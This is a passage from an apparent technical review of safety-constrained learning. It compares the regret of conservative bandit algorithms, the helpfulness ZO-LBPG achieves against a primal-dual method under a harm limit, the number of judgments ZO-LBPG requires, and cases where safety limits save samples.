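Both conservative algorithms were safer than required. MaxInP-BC was allowed to fall 5% behind the trusted item but never fell more than 0.9% behind, and BTIGW-BC was always ahead of the trusted item. Some of the extra regret therefore came from exceeding the safety requirement.

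The safety test added the most regret when $\alpha$ was small or there were many candidates. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 or more, or with only ten candidates, BTIGW-BC had no more regret than the version without a safety test, and sometimes less. A constraint that rarely prevents anything can't add much regret. Deb and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, which may explain why the conservative one sometimes did better.

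A regret ratio can be roughly converted into a ratio of comparisons. If regret without the safety test grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the extra regret has stopped growing by 10,000 rounds, as the theory suggests for long runs, MaxInP-BC needs 1.7 times as many comparisons to reach the same average regret per round as it would without the test. BTIGW-BC needs 3.6 times as many. If the same factors applied to the Google DeepMind algorithm, its tenfold saving in choices would shrink to about sixfold or threefold. The fixed extra regret would matter less in longer runs. After a million rounds, it would add only 4% for MaxInP-BC and 17% for BTIGW-BC.

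The tests don't confirm the theorems, because Deb and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence limits to get low regret. MaxInP-BC used limits 5% as wide as the theory requires, and the version without a safety test used 2%. Deb and colleagues say that the safety in these tests is therefore an experimental result, not a guaranteed one. At full width, fallbacks could continue for far longer. With ten features, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, 95% confidence, a trusted score of 0.45 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the theorem doesn't rule out fallbacks until about round 5.5 billion.

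### Helpfulness under a strict limit

The language-model test of ZO-LBPG compared it with a primal-dual method, which raises the price on harm only after a violation. Both started from the same version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and got the same number of simulated judgments, so the difference between them shows what strict safety cost in helpfulness. Helpfulness is on a scale from 0 to 5, and the final values are averages over the last 100 of 300 updates:

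| Method | Final helpfulness | Final helpfulness, feasible policies only | Infeasible policies during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.39 | – | – |
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 2.74 | 0% |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 2.86 | 43.5% |
| No constraint (one run) | 3.52 | – | 91.7% |

ZO-LBPG improved helpfulness by 0.35 points and the primal-dual method by 0.55, but part of the primal-dual gain came from policies that broke the limit. The primal-dual method gained 0.47 points if we count only the policies that stayed within the limit. ZO-LBPG achieved about three-quarters of that gain without breaking the limit during training.

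Most of the remaining difference probably comes from uncertainty about the limit. ZO-LBPG started with a safety margin of 0.89 and settled at about 0.17, roughly the width of its allowance for error. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so the operator would need about four times as many responses per update to halve the margin.

The test already used an enormous number of judgments. In each update:

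- 256 judges said whether each of 1,024 responses was acceptable, which makes 262,144 judgments.
- 256 judges compared 512 pairs for helpfulness, and 256 did so for harmlessness, which makes another 262,144.

The total is 524,288 judgments per update, or 157,286,400 over the 300 updates of a single run. A person working full time would have needed more than 200 years to make them all at ten seconds each. Google DeepMind's exploring system used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training. The two experiments had different goals, but the gap matters for anyone who wants to use ZO-LBPG with human judges.

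Live users could not supply these judgments, because normally only one person sees the answer to a prompt. An operator would have to show each user's conversation to a large panel, or replace the panel with a cost model and accept its mistakes. The test in effect replaced the panel, since its simulated judges' answers all came from the scores of an existing reward model and cost model.

The training problem was also very small. The team froze the language model and trained only eight numbers that shift its internal activity in chosen directions. They had found those directions by comparing safe with unsafe responses and more helpful with less helpful ones, using 256 labelled pairs for each comparison. When they tried directions that did not come from labelled data, helpfulness and harmlessness stayed almost the same, even when nearly every response changed. The result therefore doesn't show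 that the method could find a useful change by itself among millions of parameters.

The evidence of safety is good for the main policies and weaker for the perturbed ones. Among the main policies, the smallest estimated margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that policy could have been slightly infeasible. But if the true margin stayed near 0.17, the lowest of several hundred estimates would be about this small by chance. Each perturbed policy generated only one response, so the test could check the average margin of the 512 perturbed policies in an update, but not whether each one was feasible.

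A separate simulation shows how much extra judgments can help. It has six states, three actions and three constraints, and the starting policy is 1.44 points less helpful than the best permitted one. Each setting had ten runs:

| Simulated judgments per ZO-LBPG run | Gap closed by ZO-LBPG | Gap closed by the primal-dual method in the same setting | Infeasible primal-dual policies |
|---|---|---|---|
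| 41 million | 35% | 87% | 68.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 60% | 94% | 66.6% |

With 32 times as many judgments, ZO-LBPG closed three-fifths of the gap, up from about a third. Doubling the number of compared pairs in the larger setting raised this to 67%. More judgments make the estimated slopes more accurate, which allows longer steps. They barely reduced the primal-dual method's violations, which come from its slow reaction rather than from noise. That method's gains are somewhat inflated here, since a policy that breaks the limits can be more helpful than one that stays within them.

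### When a limit saves samples

Safety guarantees slow learning most when the unsafe choices are the informative ones, as can happen with responses that give different doses of a medicine. But avoiding unsafe choices can speed up learning if they are common and provide little information.

Prinster and colleagues found an example of this when they tested conformal policy control, which limits how far a new policy can depart from a trusted one. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of a protein design problem. Some sequences are infeasible, equivalent to proteins that no cell could produce. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The model found slightly better sequences when that share was limited to somewhat above 60%.

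Prinster and colleagues think the limit helped because an infeasible proposal wastes an evaluation. For example, reducing the infeasible share from 80% to 60% doubles the number of feasible proposals, from 200 to 400 in every 1,000. The limit then requires no extra samples as long as each feasible proposal is at least half as useful as before. The finding supports the idea that safety can save samples, but "safe" here still allows more than six in ten proposals to be infeasible.

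In a second experiment, with a stricter limit of 20%, a learner chose records from three datasets (on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use) to add to its training data. Infeasible records put nobody at risk, but Prinster and colleagues defined feasibility so that the records the learner was most uncertain about tended to be infeasible. The limit should therefore have made learning harder, yet in some cases the learner predicted more accurately with it than without it. The researchers suggest that avoiding the infeasible region made better use of the samples.

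The form of the guarantee also affects how much true content is lost. In a third experiment, the team removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions until the share of false claims met a limit. Their method, which guarantees the limit on average, kept at least as many true claims as a method that guarantees it with high probability, and often many more. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee may therefore have to give users less complete answers.

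Filtering out harmful responses avoids few wasted samples when a chatbot is already fairly safe. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, replacing every harmful response with a harmless one increases the number of harmless responses by only 0.1%, which can't make up for even a small loss of information elsewhere. Filtering helps more on prompts that often lead to harm. In Safe RLHF, 53% of the starting model's responses to the mostly provocative test prompts were harmful, so a filter that removed all the harmful ones could roughly double the share of harmless responses that the judges see.
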